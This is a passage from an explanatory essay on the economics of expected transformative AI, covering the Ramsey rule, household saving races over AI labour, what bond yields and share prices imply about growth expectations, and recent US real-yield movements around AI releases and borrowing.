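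Status is scarce in a similar way. Trammell compares his model with "keeping up with the Joneses" models, in which people care how their consumption compares with other people's. If people cared only about that comparison, a tenfold rise in everyone's consumption would cut the value of an extra dollar to exactly a tenth, whatever η is, because the dollar would be a tenth as large relative to average consumption. In the usual model with an η of 2, the value would fall to a hundredth. Concern for status can therefore be a reason for a household to save more, but a household with no pure time preference would still need a return of about 12 percent to break even.

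A utilitarian has no such reason, because one person can rise in rank only if someone else falls. If everyone saves more, nobody gains status and the supply of beaches doesn't grow. The same is true when people compete through consumption today, so this rivalry is no reason to prefer consuming now or later.

### A race to own AI's labour

Households may also compete for a share of what AI produces. The economist Caleb Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, models what they would do if wealth determined who controls AI workers. Productivity grows by 1.8 percent a year until transformative AI arrives, at a date nobody knows, and by 30 percent a year afterwards. AI also takes over all human work on arrival, and households stop earning wages from their own labour. They earn them from AI labour instead, and each household's share depends on its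 capital on that day:

AI labour of household i ∝ (kᵢ/K)^λ

Here kᵢ is the household's capital, K is the average, and λ measures how strongly a household's AI labour depends on its wealth. If λ is 0, every household receives the same amount of AI labour. If λ is 1, a household with 10 percent more capital receives 10 percent more. The total amount of AI labour is fixed, so one household can receive more only if others receive less.

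Labour earns 64 percent of income in the model, so 1 percent more capital on the day AI arrives pays for roughly 1 percent more consumption in every later year. With the model's η of 1 and ρ of about 1 percent, a household would give up about 60 percent of one year's consumption to be sure of that gain. At the start, an extra 1 percent of capital costs it only about a tenth of a year's consumption, so even a small chance that AI will arrive next year is a strong reason to save.

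Maresca runs the model with two sets of beliefs about when AI will arrive. One follows forecasts by the researcher Ajeya Cotra and the other follows the forecasting site Metaculus, which gives more weight to the next few years. These are the interest rates in the first year:

| Beliefs about arrival | λ | One-year rate | Thirty-year rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | 0 | 3.05% | 7.21% |
| Cotra | 1 | 9.85% | 12.22% |
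| Cotra | 4 | 10.87% | 13.29% |
| Metaculus | 0 | 3.07% | 5.66% |
| Metaculus | 1 | 16.34% | 12.47% |
| Metaculus | 4 | 18.51% | 15.44% |

Without the race, households follow the argument for saving less and, for the first 5 to 12 years, consume more than the economy produces by running down its capital. With the race and λ at 1, they start by saving about 80 percent of output, and so cut their consumption by about 70 percent. Maresca admits this is extreme and suggests that limits on borrowing, differing beliefs or gradual automation would give more plausible figures.

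In this model, interest rates are high even though people save a lot, which usually lowers rates. Heavy saving does lower the return on capital itself, because each extra machine adds less to output. But owning capital also brings a share of AI labour, and owning bonds does not. Lenders want compensation for giving up that share, so the interest rate on bonds rises above the return on capital. The Ramsey rule still holds for bonds. With these values of η and ρ, a one-year rate of 16 percent means that households expect consumption to rise by roughly 15 percent over the next year, from the very low level to which they have cut it.

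Maresca compares the race to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person's best choice leaves everyone worse off. If ten households own $100,000 each and will share ten AI workers in proportion to their wealth, each will get one worker. If one household saves another $10,000, it will get 1.09 workers and the others will get slightly less than one each. If all ten save another $10,000, each will still get one worker, but they will have given up consumption for capital whose ordinary return was too low to justify it.

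A household in this position has a good reason to save more, but a government that cares about everyone's wellbeing does not have the same reason to encourage saving. The government could end the race by promising every household an equal share of AI labour, which would set λ to zero.

The model does not specify how wealth would bring control of AI labour, beyond a mention of markets and politics, and this matters for deciding how to save. If households had to buy shares in AI companies to get that control, the price of those shares would rise until they were no better an investment than other assets, and owning a warehouse would give no special claim on AI.

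### Would the extra saving be wasted?

In an online discussion of the paper, one critic objected that household saving would help pay for data centres and other AI infrastructure, so more saving would bring transformative AI and its benefits to everyone sooner. Maresca's model excludes this possibility because it fixes both the probable arrival dates and the amount of AI labour.

Maresca called the criticism reasonable and agreed that the model leaves out a real link between investment and the arrival of AI. But he thought the race mattered too, and quoted a prediction by Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, that companies would build too much as they all rushed to expand. He added that the extra capital would eventually let people consume more even if transformative AI never came. He also said he did not intend to make strong claims about social welfare, but the paper is less cautious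 and concludes that the race leaves all households worse off.

The critic is right that high saving need not be wasteful, since the planner in GATE invests heavily in AI without competing against anyone. But a household competing for AI labour gains both from the AI labour its saving helps to create and from the AI labour it takes from others. Only the first gain is a reason for society to save more. If the second is large, households could save too much even when AI is well worth building.

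### What each objection predicts for interest rates

With ρ at 1 percent and η at 1.5, the original Ramsey rule gives an interest rate of 16 percent when consumption grows by 10 percent a year. The objections change that prediction in different ways.

| Objection | Utilitarian case for saving less | A household's own reason to save | Interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| New products absorb much of people's money | Weaker | Stronger | 4% if the product range grows by 8% a year |
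| Existing products get better | Weaker only if η is below one | Stronger only if η is below one | Lower only if η is below one |
| People care only about relative consumption | No reason to favour either date | Stronger if η is above one | 11% |
| Wealth brings control of AI labour | Weaker only if saving builds useful AI | Much stronger | 10–16% for one year, before growth speeds up |

New products can make the interest rate lower than the original rule predicts without making it lower than it is today. The rate falls only if AI narrows the gap between consumption growth and growth in the product range. If consumption now grows by 2 percent a year and the product range by 1 percent, the gap is one percentage point. If AI raised consumption growth to 10 percent, the product range would have to grow by more than 9 percent a year for the rate to fall.

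In both Decker's and Maresca's accounts, people save more because they expect powerful AI, but Decker expects interest rates to fall and Maresca expects them to rise. A high saving rate alone therefore couldn't distinguish the two explanations. A low interest rate is ambiguous too, because savers might expect either little growth or so many new things to buy that extra money will keep its value.

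## What would interest rates and share prices show if savers expected transformative AI?

Interest rates are the most direct sign of whether savers expect AI to make them rich. If enough people expected to be rich within thirty years, they would lend less and borrow more, which would raise the rate on thirty-year loans now.

Chow and colleagues made this argument in their January 2023 post, which they have since turned into an academic paper. They looked for signs of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and assumed that it would raise growth to 30 percent a year. They used real interest rates on government bonds whose payments rise with inflation. The US thirty-year rate ended 2022 at 1.6 percent, which seemed far too low for investors who expected such growth. So either investors did not expect transformative AI within the next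 30 to 50 years, or they were wrong and anyone who knew better could profit. (Fear that AI will cause human extinction would also raise rates, since people would have less reason to save for years they might not live to see.)

With log utility (η = 1), ρ at 1 percent and growth of 2 percent, the Ramsey rule gives a thirty-year rate of 3 percent. Suppose everyone learns that growth will jump to 30 percent in ten years and stay there. Growth over the thirty years will then average (10 × 2 + 20 × 30)/30 = 20.7 percent, so the thirty-year rate rises at once to about 21.7 percent. The ten-year rate stays at 3 percent, because a ten-year loan ends before the fast growth begins. (The rise would be smaller if people could consume more now by investing less.)

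Companies can push rates up too. In the Mercatus Center interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (March 2026), Halperin says that borrowing for data centres is probably already raising rates, and mentions that Meta had recently borrowed about $27 billion in a single bond issue. A rise in rates might therefore come from companies that expect to profit from AI, even if households have not changed their plans. In Maresca's race to own AI labour, rates rise even though households save more. So high rates would be a sign that someone expects AI to matter, but not proof that savers are acting on the argument for saving less.

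### How much can a bond yield reveal?

Nobody is certain that growth will jump to 30 percent, and uncertainty again makes a big difference. Take a bond that pays one dollar, adjusted for inflation, in thirty years. Its price today is

P = e^(−30ρ) × E[u′(c₃₀)/u′(c₀)]

where E is the average over possible futures, and its yearly yield is −ln(P)/30. If growth is sure to stay at 2 percent, the bond costs about 41 cents. If growth is sure to jump to 30 percent after ten years, it costs only 0.15 cents, because a dollar will be worth so little to people that rich.

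With a 20 percent chance of the jump, the price is 0.8 × 41 + 0.2 × 0.15, or about 33 cents, which implies a yield of only about 3.7 percent.

| Chance of the jump | Price of the bond | Thirty-year rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40.7 cents | 3.0% |
| 10% | 36.6 cents | 3.3% |
| 20% | 32.6 cents | 3.7% |
| 50% | 20.4 cents | 5.3% |
| 90% | 4.2 cents | 10.6% |
| 100% | 0.15 cents | 21.7% |

More than half of the total rise comes from going from 90 percent confidence to certainty.

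The rich future can make the bond nearly worthless, but it cannot make its value negative. If p is the chance of the jump, the price therefore cannot fall below 1 − p times its ordinary level, and the yield cannot rise by more than

−ln(1 − p)/30

For a 50 percent chance, this ceiling is 2.3 percentage points. It does not depend on η or on how fast the economy grows after the jump, so someone who expects growth of 100 percent a year rather than 30 percent should expect only a slightly higher bond yield, if any.

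In this example, the twenty-year bond rate is more informative than the thirty-year rate because it responds more to expected AI growth. A 20 percent chance of the jump raises it from 3 to about 4 percent. Together, the two rates imply that a loan from year ten to year twenty would pay 5.1 percent, but a loan from year twenty to year thirty only 3.1 percent. The later loan's rate depends almost entirely on the future with ordinary growth, because the rich future has so little weight in the pricing by year twenty.

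### What the probabilities in the post imply

In the model that Chow and colleagues use, transformative AI has some chance of arriving each year. When it arrives, growth usually jumps from 1.8 to 30 percent, but in 15 percent of cases AI causes extinction instead, which affects rates in much the same way. They give most of their probabilities for 2043, but a thirty-year bond bought at the start of 2023 matures in 2053, and AI could also arrive in those last ten years. The table therefore adds the chance of arrival within thirty years, which follows from their assumptions, and the ceiling that this chance implies.

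| Their assumption | Chance within thirty years | Ceiling on the rise | Rise in their model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | about 16% | 0.6 points | 0.5 points |
| 20% by 2043 | about 30% | 1.2 points | 1.1 points |
| 45% by 2043 | about 63% | 3.3 points | 3 points |
| 50% by 2032 | 87.5% | 6.9 points | 6.5 points |
| 50% by 2027 | 98% | 13.9 points | 13 points |

Their results are close to the ceiling in every row. The third row follows the forecasts of Ajeya Cotra, which Maresca also used.

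From these figures, they concluded that investors were "decisively rejecting" the arrival of transformative AI within ten years. This part of the argument is strong because real rates in their data had never exceeded 5 percent, so a rise of 6.5 points would have been hard to miss.

They also concluded that investors did not expect AI to arrive even as soon as Cotra forecast. The evidence for this is weaker because it depends on what the rate would have been without AI, which nobody can observe. Their model puts that rate at 2.8 percent, well above the 1.6 percent that bonds paid. They acknowledge that such models usually predict rates that are too high, and argue that the predicted change is more informative than the level. But if the rate without AI would have been 0.5 percent, then 1.6 percent is exactly what their model predicts when investors see a 20 percent chance of transformative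 AI by 2043.

Halperin made a narrower claim in the 2026 interview. The thirty-year real rate was then 2.75 percent, and he thought this showed that investors were not confidently expecting growth of 30 percent, or even 10 percent, any time soon. But he said it would be hard to tell from interest rates whether investors expected 5 percent growth.

### Saving as a precaution

AI could also make people less sure how rich they will be, which is a reason to save more. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, add this effect to the Ramsey rule. If the uncertainty about growth follows a bell curve with standard deviation s, the rule becomes approximately

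r = ρ + ηg − ½η²s²

If η is 2 and AI raises expected growth from 2 to 3 percent, the higher growth alone would raise the interest rate by two percentage points. But if AI also raises the standard deviation of yearly growth from 2 to 10 percentage points, the last term lowers the rate by 1.9 points, so the rate hardly changes even though people expect to be richer on average.

Uncertainty about who will gain has a similar effect. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) reproduces the abstract of a newer paper by Maresca. In that paper, AI automates most human work and raises growth from 2 to 11 percent, yet the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. The equity premium, which is the extra return investors demand for holding shares instead of safe assets, rises from 6 to over 20 percent. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) explains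 how this can happen. AI moves wealth towards owners of risky assets. Many bondholders own few of these assets and live on wages, so they may expect to consume less even as the economy grows, and they save more to prepare.

Chow and colleagues anticipated the objection that only a few people would benefit, and replied that interest rates depend most on the people with the most wealth. Even if only a small elite became very rich, its wish to consume more now would push rates up. This argument holds if the future rich know who they are and borrow against their gains. If they are unsure, even the owners of AI companies may want to hold safe bonds. Chow and colleagues also argued that 30 percent growth would be impossible unless the benefits reached the whole economy, but an economy can produce far more without paying its workers more.

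### Do interest rates follow expected growth?

Chow and colleagues (2023) test the link between growth and interest rates across countries. For fourteen countries, they measure real rates using the yields on inflation-linked bonds. For a much larger group, they take the yield on ordinary ten-year government bonds and subtract the inflation that professional forecasters expect, using surveys that cover 89 countries. They then subtract an estimate of each government's default risk, based on the price of insurance against default.

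The same surveys ask forecasters how fast they expect each economy to grow over the next ten years. Chow and colleagues compared changes in those growth forecasts with changes in real rates, from one survey to the next and over periods of two and five years. When expected growth rose by one percentage point, real rates rose by between 0.2 and 1 point, depending on the measure, with an average of 0.53.

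In the standard model, this slope equals η. The estimate of 0.53 is much lower than most estimates of η from saving, taxes and happiness surveys. It is not good evidence that η is below one, because errors in measuring investors' expectations tend to push the slope towards zero. Chow and colleagues put little weight on the exact figure. If the slope were 0.53 at every rate of growth, an increase in expected growth from 2 to 10 percent would raise real rates by about 4 percentage points, compared with 12 if η were 1.5.

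Changes in expected growth explain only 1 to 10 percent of the variation in changes in real rates. The main results exclude cases where growth forecasts moved by more than half a percentage point between surveys, although the link is still positive when they are included. So the main results come from small changes in expectations, and using them to predict the effect of 30 percent growth is a very long extrapolation.

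Real rates also seem to predict growth. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real rates tended to be followed by ten years of faster growth. On that pattern, the US ten-year rate at the end of 2022 implied growth of 2.6 percent a year for the next decade. But inflation-linked bonds are so new that these countries have only two to four decades of data, and so few separate ten-year periods to compare. The countries' growth rates also tend to move together.

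None of this shows that expected growth causes higher rates. The 2023 paper had an unfinished section meant to test this with news about patents, which can change growth expectations for reasons unrelated to interest rates. The abstract of the December 2024 version, reproduced in Climateer Investing's *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates* (2025), does claim to show causation. Andrews and Farboodi describe the evidence in the June 2026 version more cautiously, as a positive correlation between medium-term real rates and both expected and actual growth.

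They contrast it with earlier studies that found a modest or negative link, including James Hamilton and colleagues (2016), Kurt Lunsford and Kenneth West (2019), and Kenneth Rogoff and colleagues (2024). These studies used shorter-term interest rates, other ways of estimating expected inflation, or both. In *High Real Interest Rates Because of Incipient Rapid Growth?* (September 2026), Chinn used a graph from Hamilton and colleagues to question the economist Stephen Miran's claim that investors' hopes of rapid growth explain today's high real rates.

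Such studies might miss a real link for two reasons. When a central bank raises short-term rates to fight inflation, it slows the economy for a year or two, so high rates can coincide with low growth even if fast growth raises rates in the long run. Estimates of expected inflation can also be badly wrong. Many researchers, including Lunsford and West, estimate it from past inflation. In September 2023, when US inflation was falling from 3.7 percent, that method would have predicted another 3.7 percent, but professional forecasters expected 2.7 percent. The method would have made the real rate look a percentage point too low.

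Rogoff and colleagues study rates back to 1311, long before inflation-linked bonds existed. The risk of default also changed over that period. Chow and colleagues cite earlier research by Paul Schmelzing, one of Rogoff's co-authors, in which real rates rose sharply during the Napoleonic Wars. They suspect rates rose because lenders feared governments would not repay them, not because people had become less willing to save.

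These criticisms make the evidence for a weak link less convincing, but they don't show that the link is strong. Over recent decades, rich countries' growth prospects have changed by a percentage point or two, while ageing populations, central banks and fear of recession have also moved interest rates. Growth of 30 percent might overwhelm these other influences, as Chow and colleagues argue, but there is no modern example to test that.

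### Would traders bet on it?

The argument also assumes that people who expect transformative AI trade on that belief. In the comments on the post by Chow and colleagues, one reader objected that prices reflect only what traders think about, and that hardly any trader had considered how likely transformative AI was. Others replied that AI was already famous and that anyone who foresaw more than other traders could make a great deal of money. According to the post, a three-percentage-point rise in long-term rates would cut the value of US government bonds by about $1 trillion, and someone who had bet against those bonds could collect part of that.

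The post also gives examples of investors discovering information very early. In 1954 the economist Armen Alchian saw that the share prices of lithium producers had soared after the first hydrogen bomb tests, although the government had not revealed that the bombs used lithium. But some people already knew about the lithium, and investors could act on that information at once, whereas nobody yet knows what AI will do to growth in the 2040s.

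In Future of Life Institute's *What Markets Tell Us About AI Timelines (with Basil Halperin)*, Halperin accepts that markets are worse at pricing distant events. He compares this with betting on US presidential elections, where the odds four years before the vote often greatly overstate the chances of candidates with no real hope of winning. Betting against those candidates would tie up money for four years that could earn more elsewhere, so the odds stay wrong.

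Betting against long-term bonds is riskier still. A fund of long-dated inflation-linked bonds would lose about 60 percent of its value if rates rose by three percentage points. But if rates first fell by one point, a trader betting against the fund would lose about 20 percent and might have to give up before the bet paid off. The trader also needs other investors to change their minds soon. If rates rise only when the growth arrives, the trader will collect the winnings when everyone is already rich and, by the argument's own logic, extra money is worth much less.

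Some investors have still made large bets on AI. Halperin mentions that Aschenbrenner, who expects growth of 30 percent or more and rising interest rates, runs a hedge fund of about $1.5 billion. The fund is less than one ten-thousandth the size of the $17 trillion in US government bonds that private investors held when Chow and colleagues wrote their post. Average ten-year growth forecasts from investment banks and consultancies had barely changed by then.

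If most savers have never considered the possibility of 30 percent growth, they won't save less in anticipation of it. Low interest rates are then still good evidence about what savers expect, but much weaker evidence about whether the growth will come.

### Why share prices could move either way

The large rise in the value of AI companies since 2022 is harder to interpret than a change in the price of safe bonds. Andrews and Farboodi point out that share prices depend on both the payments investors expect and the rate at which they discount those payments. A safe bond pays a fixed amount, so only a change in the discount rate can change its price.

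Suppose a share pays a dividend D this year, and its dividends will grow at rate g forever. At a required return of r, its price is D/(r − g), because the growth of dividends offsets part of the discounting. If dividends grow as fast as consumption and there is no risk, the Ramsey rule gives r = ρ + ηg. The price of the share, as a multiple of its dividend, is then

price/dividend = 1/(ρ + (η − 1)g)

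Faster growth raises this multiple if η is below one and lowers it if η is above one. The table shows the results with ρ at 1 percent.

| η | Growth of 2% | Growth of 4% | Growth of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 167 | 500 | no finite price |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1.5 | 50 | 33 | 17 |
| 2 | 33 | 20 | 9 |

With η = 2, a rise in growth from 2 to 10 percent raises the required return from 5 to 21 percent, which lowers share prices more than faster dividend growth raises them. If investors learned that this rise in growth would come in ten years, the price-dividend multiple would drop immediately from 33 to about 15, before dividend growth changed.

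This is the earlier rule for savers who live on capital, since the multiple is their wealth divided by their yearly consumption. (One sentence in the 2023 paper by Chow and colleagues states the condition on η the wrong way round, but the paper's own example agrees with the formula.)

The formula applies to the average share, not to the companies that gain most from AI. If η is 2 and the economy grows by 10 percent a year, a company would have to increase its dividends by 18 percent a year to keep its multiple at 33. No company could do that forever, because its dividends would eventually exceed the output of the whole economy. But a few years of very fast growth could make its shares far more valuable while most others fell, so the rise in AI shares does not show that investors expect the whole economy to grow faster.

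Shareholders also might not receive all the profits. According to the 2023 paper, a government could nationalise a company that built transformative AI, or the company might have promised to give away its largest profits. Unlisted companies might also earn the profits.

### Shares as insurance against AI

People might buy AI shares because they fear AI, not because they expect to become rich. For example, a worker who might lose her job to AI could buy shares that would pay most if that happened. Andrew Chen's *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) examines this possibility, according to Andrews and Farboodi.

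Suppose she sees a 10 percent chance that AI will transform the economy. An AI share will pay her $10 if it does and $1 if it doesn't, so its average payment is $1.90. The table shows the most she should pay for one share, and for a bond that is sure to pay $1, if η is 2 and we ignore interest and impatience.

| If AI transforms the economy | Worth of a dollar to her then | AI share | Safe bond |
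|---|---|---|---|
| Her consumption halves | 4 times as much | $4.90 | $1.30 |
| Her consumption doubles | a quarter as much | $1.15 | $0.93 |

The investor should pay four times as much for the AI share if AI will make her poorer. She should also pay more for the bond, and a higher bond price means a lower interest rate. So investors' worries about their wages could lead to both expensive AI shares and low interest rates.

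If AI might halve a saver's consumption, she should save more and put some of the money into AI shares, even though AI would make the economy as a whole much richer.

### What AI companies' spending implies

Companies' investments also reveal what they expect. Wachter and Wachter estimated how much growth would justify the capital spending of five US technology firms (Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle). The firms spent a total of $155 billion in 2022, and Wachter and Wachter estimate that the firms will spend about $1.1 trillion in 2027, or 3.4 percent of US output.

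A profit-maximizing company adds capital until the last unit earns only the required return. If it suddenly wants far more capital, it must expect capital to become more productive. On this reasoning, the planned spending makes sense if productivity in the AI sector has jumped to about 2.7 times its previous level. That jump would raise US output by about 5 percent by 2030. Wachter and Wachter then assume a 50 percent chance of another jump of the same size in each of two years. One more jump would bring the total gain in output to about 20 percent, and two more would bring it to 58 percent.

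For the years after 2030, they use share prices to estimate a 4 percent chance each year of a further jump. On that estimate, productivity in the AI sector would grow by about 7 percent a year on average, and so would the whole economy once AI dominated it. But growth varies widely around that average, and in 44 percent of their simulations no further jump happens between 2030 and 2050.

The method depends on the companies being right about their returns. They could be overbuilding, as Nadella predicted, or relying on forecasts as optimistic as those of the late 1990s. AI investment is already larger relative to the economy than telecommunications investment was at its peak in those years. So the estimate shows what would have to be true for the spending to be profitable, and measures the expectations of a few companies rather than most savers.

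Even if savers shared these expectations, interest rates might rise only slightly. Wachter and Wachter use Epstein-Zin preferences, with η = 1 for choices over time. In the version of their model where AI already dominates the economy, the possibility of further jumps adds about 3.7 percentage points to expected growth. If that extra growth were certain, the safe interest rate would rise by about the same amount. With risk aversion of 3, it rises only from 3.6 to 4.2 percent, because cautious savers plan mostly for years without a jump. The equity premium rises by about three percentage points.

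Because η is exactly one in their model, the total value of shares and other wealth relative to consumption would stay the same even if investors expected much faster growth.

Rates on US government bonds might rise by even less than safe rates in general. Faster growth would make the government's debt easier to repay, so lenders would worry less about default. Wachter and Wachter estimate that this could offset 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points of the increase. If safe rates rose by 0.5 points, government bond rates would rise by 0.1 to 0.3 points.

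## What has the bond market done, and does AI explain it?

Long-term real yields on US government bonds have risen by more than three percentage points since late 2021. Borrowing by AI companies probably explains part of the rise in 2026. But most of the increase came before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and nobody has shown that any of it came from people saving less because they expect AI to make them rich.

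### Real yields since 2020

From April 2020 to the end of 2021, the thirty-year real yield was usually below zero, so lenders were accepting a small loss after inflation. The table gives monthly averages from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED series *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 30-Year Constant Maturity*. The last figure is a daily value from the Federal Reserve's *H.15 Selected Interest Rates* (2026).

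| Date | Thirty-year real yield |
|---|---|
| January 2020 | 0.43% |
| November 2021 | −0.44% |
| November 2022 | 1.60% |
| October 2023 | 2.48% |
| September 2024 | 1.93% |
| May 2025 | 2.62% |
| March 2026 | 2.62% |
| May 2026 | 2.73% |
| August 4, 2026 | 2.96% |

The average for May 2026 is the highest since the series began in 2010. (The 2.75 percent that Halperin mentioned in March was slightly above that month's average.) In mid-August the yield was about 3 percent, close to an 18-year high (Robertson 2026, *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*).

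Two points of the 3.4-point rise between November 2021 and August 2026 had come by November 2022, while the Federal Reserve was raising short-term rates to fight inflation. Few investors had thought much about AI before OpenAI released ChatGPT on the last day of that month. That leaves 1.4 points that AI might explain.

If all of those 1.4 points came from higher expected growth and η is 1.5, investors would now expect growth over the next thirty years to be about 0.9 points a year faster than they did in 2022. If the thirty-year yield rose instead because investors came to believe that growth might jump to 30 percent, they would have to put the chance of that at one in three or more.

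Yields at different maturities give little support to the idea that investors expect such a jump. In the earlier example, a 20 percent chance of a jump in ten years made a loan from year ten to year twenty pay two percentage points more than a loan from year twenty to year thirty. Real yields on August 4 imply that the earlier loan pays less, at roughly 3.1 percent compared with 3.4 percent for the later one. However, the difference in the example would be smaller if investors had no idea when the jump would come, and lenders usually want extra compensation for very long loans, which could hide a slightly higher rate on the earlier loan.

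The ten-year real yield has kept rising, from 2.40 percent on August 4 to 2.91 percent on December 2, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026). The ordinary thirty-year yield, which includes compensation for inflation, peaked at 5.66 percent on October 5 and fell to about 5.3 percent by November 23, according to Dow Jones' *30-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 5.295%* (2026). If investors expected the same inflation on November 23 as in early August, the thirty-year real yield was about 3.1 percent.

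News reports have often blamed inflation for the rise in ordinary yields. In August, *US 30-year yields hit highest level since 2007* (Banerjee, 2026) pointed to the US-Iran war and oil prices above $90 a barrel. In September, *Why Treasury yields are ripping higher* (Phillips, 2026) listed inflation, strong growth, data-centre borrowing and expected rate rises by the Federal Reserve. But between early August and early December, the ordinary ten-year yield rose slightly less than the real one, so investors do not seem to expect more inflation over the next decade than they did in August.

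Inflation may still have raised real yields by leading investors to expect higher short-term rates. Between early August and late November, the two-year yield rose by about half a percentage point, while the thirty-year yield rose by only about a tenth. Two-year yields depend mostly on what the Federal Reserve is likely to do soon, so the latest rise seems to reflect investors' expectations for the next few years more than their expectations for the 2040s.

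### Three reasons for higher real rates

Real interest rates rise when people want to save less or when someone wants to borrow more. Three changes of this kind could have raised them:

- People save less because they expect AI to make them richer.
- Companies borrow more to build AI.
- Governments borrow more to cover their deficits.

The Ramsey argument predicts lower saving by people who expect to be richer, not more borrowing by companies. In a closed economy, lower saving would reduce investment, whereas borrowing to build data centres increases it. AI investment is booming, which suggests that companies' borrowing has had the stronger influence on interest rates, although people could also be saving less.

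Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and similar companies sold almost $220 billion of bonds between January and mid-August 2026, compared with $108 billion in all of 2025, according to Robertson. The US government was on course to borrow about $1.9 trillion for the year, or 6 percent of GDP. Vivek Paul of the BlackRock Investment Institute called the result a "competition for capital".

If the companies kept selling bonds at the same pace, their sales for the year would exceed those of 2025 by about $240 billion, or 0.8 percent of GDP. Research on government deficits gives a rough idea of what that could do to interest rates. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r∗?*, cite a 2009 study by Laubach, which found that long-term real rates rise by about 25 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) when the projected deficit rises by 1 percent of GDP.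 They also cite a survey of research by Gust and Skaperdas that puts the effect at only 1 to 6 basis points.

On those figures, the additional AI borrowing would raise real yields by 1 to 20 basis points. The thirty-year real yield rose by about 40 basis points between December 2025 and early August 2026, so AI borrowing might explain up to half of that rise. The effect could be larger, because companies also pay for data centres with cash they could otherwise have lent. It could be smaller if some of the new bonds replaced old debts, or if lenders expect the boom to be short.

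Real yields have also risen in countries with much less AI borrowing. In August, British and German ten-year real yields were near their highest in more than a decade. Al Cattermole, a fund manager at Mirabaud, told Robertson that spending on defence, energy security and infrastructure mattered more than AI in Europe. Central banks have also stopped the bond purchases that used to hold yields down.

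Some investors think expected growth is part of the explanation. In *Bond market may be pricing AI productivity gains as yields rise* (Yasmin, 2026), Jacob Manoukian of JPMorgan Private Bank suggests that investors may be anticipating higher productivity from AI. Even if he is right, yields may have risen because companies are borrowing more, not because households are saving less.

### Did news about deficits or AI raise the natural rate?

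Christensen and Rudebusch use timing to separate the possible causes. They study the natural rate of interest, or r*, the short-term real interest rate expected once temporary disturbances have passed. This rate should depend on lasting influences such as growth, saving and public debt, not on how the Federal Reserve responds to this year's inflation.

Nobody can observe r* directly, so Christensen and Rudebusch estimate it for each day using four models based on bond prices. The models calculate the average short-term real rate that investors expect between five and ten years ahead. To do this, they remove the term premium, the extra return investors want for the risk of holding long-term bonds.

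They then add up the changes in r* during three-day windows around two kinds of news:

- 52 events that told investors something about future deficits, such as official estimates of what a new law would cost, or an election result
- 26 dates on which OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or xAI released a major AI model

If one kind of news had caused most of the rise in r*, most of the rise should have happened in the windows for that kind of news. The table shows how much each estimate changed, in basis points, from its low point in 2020 or 2021 to the end of September 2025.

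| Days counted | Average of the four models | Range |
|---|---|---|
| All days | +116 | +96 to +147 |
| Around fiscal news | +23 | +17 to +34 |
| Around AI releases | −28 | −35 to −23 |
| Around Federal Reserve meetings | −23 | −39 to −6 |

Fiscal news accounts for about a fifth of the rise, but Christensen and Rudebusch think this may be an overestimate because they chose a long list of events. The effect is also small enough that it could be due to chance. r* fell around AI releases, so the releases explain none of the rise.

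They included Federal Reserve meetings because investors might wait for the central bank to interpret other news. Hillenbrand had found that nearly all of the long decline in yields before mid-2021 happened around these meetings. But since 2020, r* has risen overall despite falling slightly around them, a rise that Christensen and Rudebusch call a puzzle.

This method works better for deficits than for AI, because Congress passes a law on a known date. Investors also learn about AI from company accounts, spending plans and their own use of it, mostly outside the windows. The data also end before the surge in AI borrowing in 2026.

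r* also excludes the term premium, where a large increase in the supply of bonds might have its largest effect. In the fiscal windows since 2020, the ordinary ten-year yield rose by a total of 65 basis points, several times as much as most r* estimates. That rise could also be chance, but it suggests that deficits may affect bond yields more than they affect r*.

The difference is also large in the AI windows, where the ten-year real yield fell by a total of about 97 basis points and r* fell by less than a third of that.

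### What happens to yields when companies release new AI models

Christensen and Rudebusch took their approach to AI dates from Andrews and Farboodi, who found that yields fall around major AI releases. The July 2026 version of Andrews and Farboodi's study covers 30 dates, from ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to GPT-5.2's in December 2025. On average, ordinary US government bond yields fell by more than 10 basis points at some maturities and were still lower about six weeks later. Real yields also fell.

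With only 30 dates, a few unrelated events could produce such a pattern, so Andrews and Farboodi tested how easily it could arise by chance. In one test, they picked 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years and measured how yields moved around each set. In another, they kept the true dates but shifted the record of yields forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days.

They also sorted the releases using Metaculus forecasts of when the first general AI system will arrive. The median forecast moved earlier around the time of 17 releases, which they treat as good news about AI progress, and later around the time of the other 13.

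The table shows how likely a yield change as large as the observed one would be if releases had no effect. The figures account for Andrews and Farboodi testing many maturities. The windows cover 15 or 30 trading days on each side of a release.

| Releases | Random dates, 15 days | Random dates, 30 days | Shifted yields, 15 days | Shifted yields, 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 4% | 13% | 8% | 15% |
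| 17 with good news | 0.7% | 4% | 3% | 12% |
| 13 with bad news | 98% | 74% | 100% | 100% |

The evidence for good-news releases is fairly strong over the shorter window and weaker over the longer one. A third test compared the size of each change in yields with that of the change in the forecast. Over the shorter window, yields fell most around the releases that moved the forecast forward to a much earlier date than other releases did, but over the longer window there was no clear link.

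The result for good-news releases does not depend on any single date, but it loses statistical significance when Andrews and Farboodi leave out certain groups of two or three dates. It also holds at long maturities when they compare the releases with Federal Reserve meetings, inflation reports or Treasury auctions instead of random days.

The timing is odd, however, because yields start to fall 10 to 15 trading days before a release. Some outsiders do see models early, but the AI evaluator METR, for example, got access to GPT-4.5 only seven days before the public did. Christensen and Rudebusch prefer three-day windows because unrelated news is much more likely to affect yields over several weeks.

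### What the falls would mean for growth

Andrews and Farboodi use a model much like the Ramsey rule to infer from the falls how expectations of growth changed. If η is 2, the average release would have lowered expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, which lowers the interest rate by twice as much, or 0.098 points.

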